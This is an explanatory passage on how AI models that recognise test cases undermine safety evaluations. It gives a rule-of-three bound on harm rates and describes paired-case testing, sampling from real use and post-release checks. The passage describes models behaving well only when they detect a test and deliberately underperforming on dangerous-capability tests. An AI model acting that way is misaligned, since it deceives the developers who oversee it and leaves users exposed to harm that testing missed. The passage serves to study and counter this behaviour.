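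Such a remark does not prove that the model would have acted differently otherwise, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. But even partial recognition can weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of test cases and always behaves well in those, while in all other cases, including real use, it causes harm at a rate *p*. Its harm rate in the test is then (1 − *q*)*p*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about

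*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)].

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of harm in use is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them as tests and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. In a test for a dangerous ability, the model might instead do badly on purpose, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the ability was absent.

Testers can turn the worry into the hypothesis that the model behaves the same whether or not a case looks like a test. They can write pairs of cases that differ only in clues that the case is a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and compare the results. A clear difference refutes the hypothesis. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have identified both versions as tests from a clue that the testers overlooked.

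The best remedy is to take the test cases from real use. With users' permission, a developer can give a new model a random sample of requests that people sent to an earlier one, and compare its answers with those it gives in ordinary tests. This works well for single answers but is harder when a model acts over many steps, because its actions change what happens next. The developer must then simulate the replies of websites and colleagues, and a poor simulation gives the model new clues that it is being tested. Checking a random sample of the model's work after release avoids the simulation, but it can find a harmful action only after the model has taken it.
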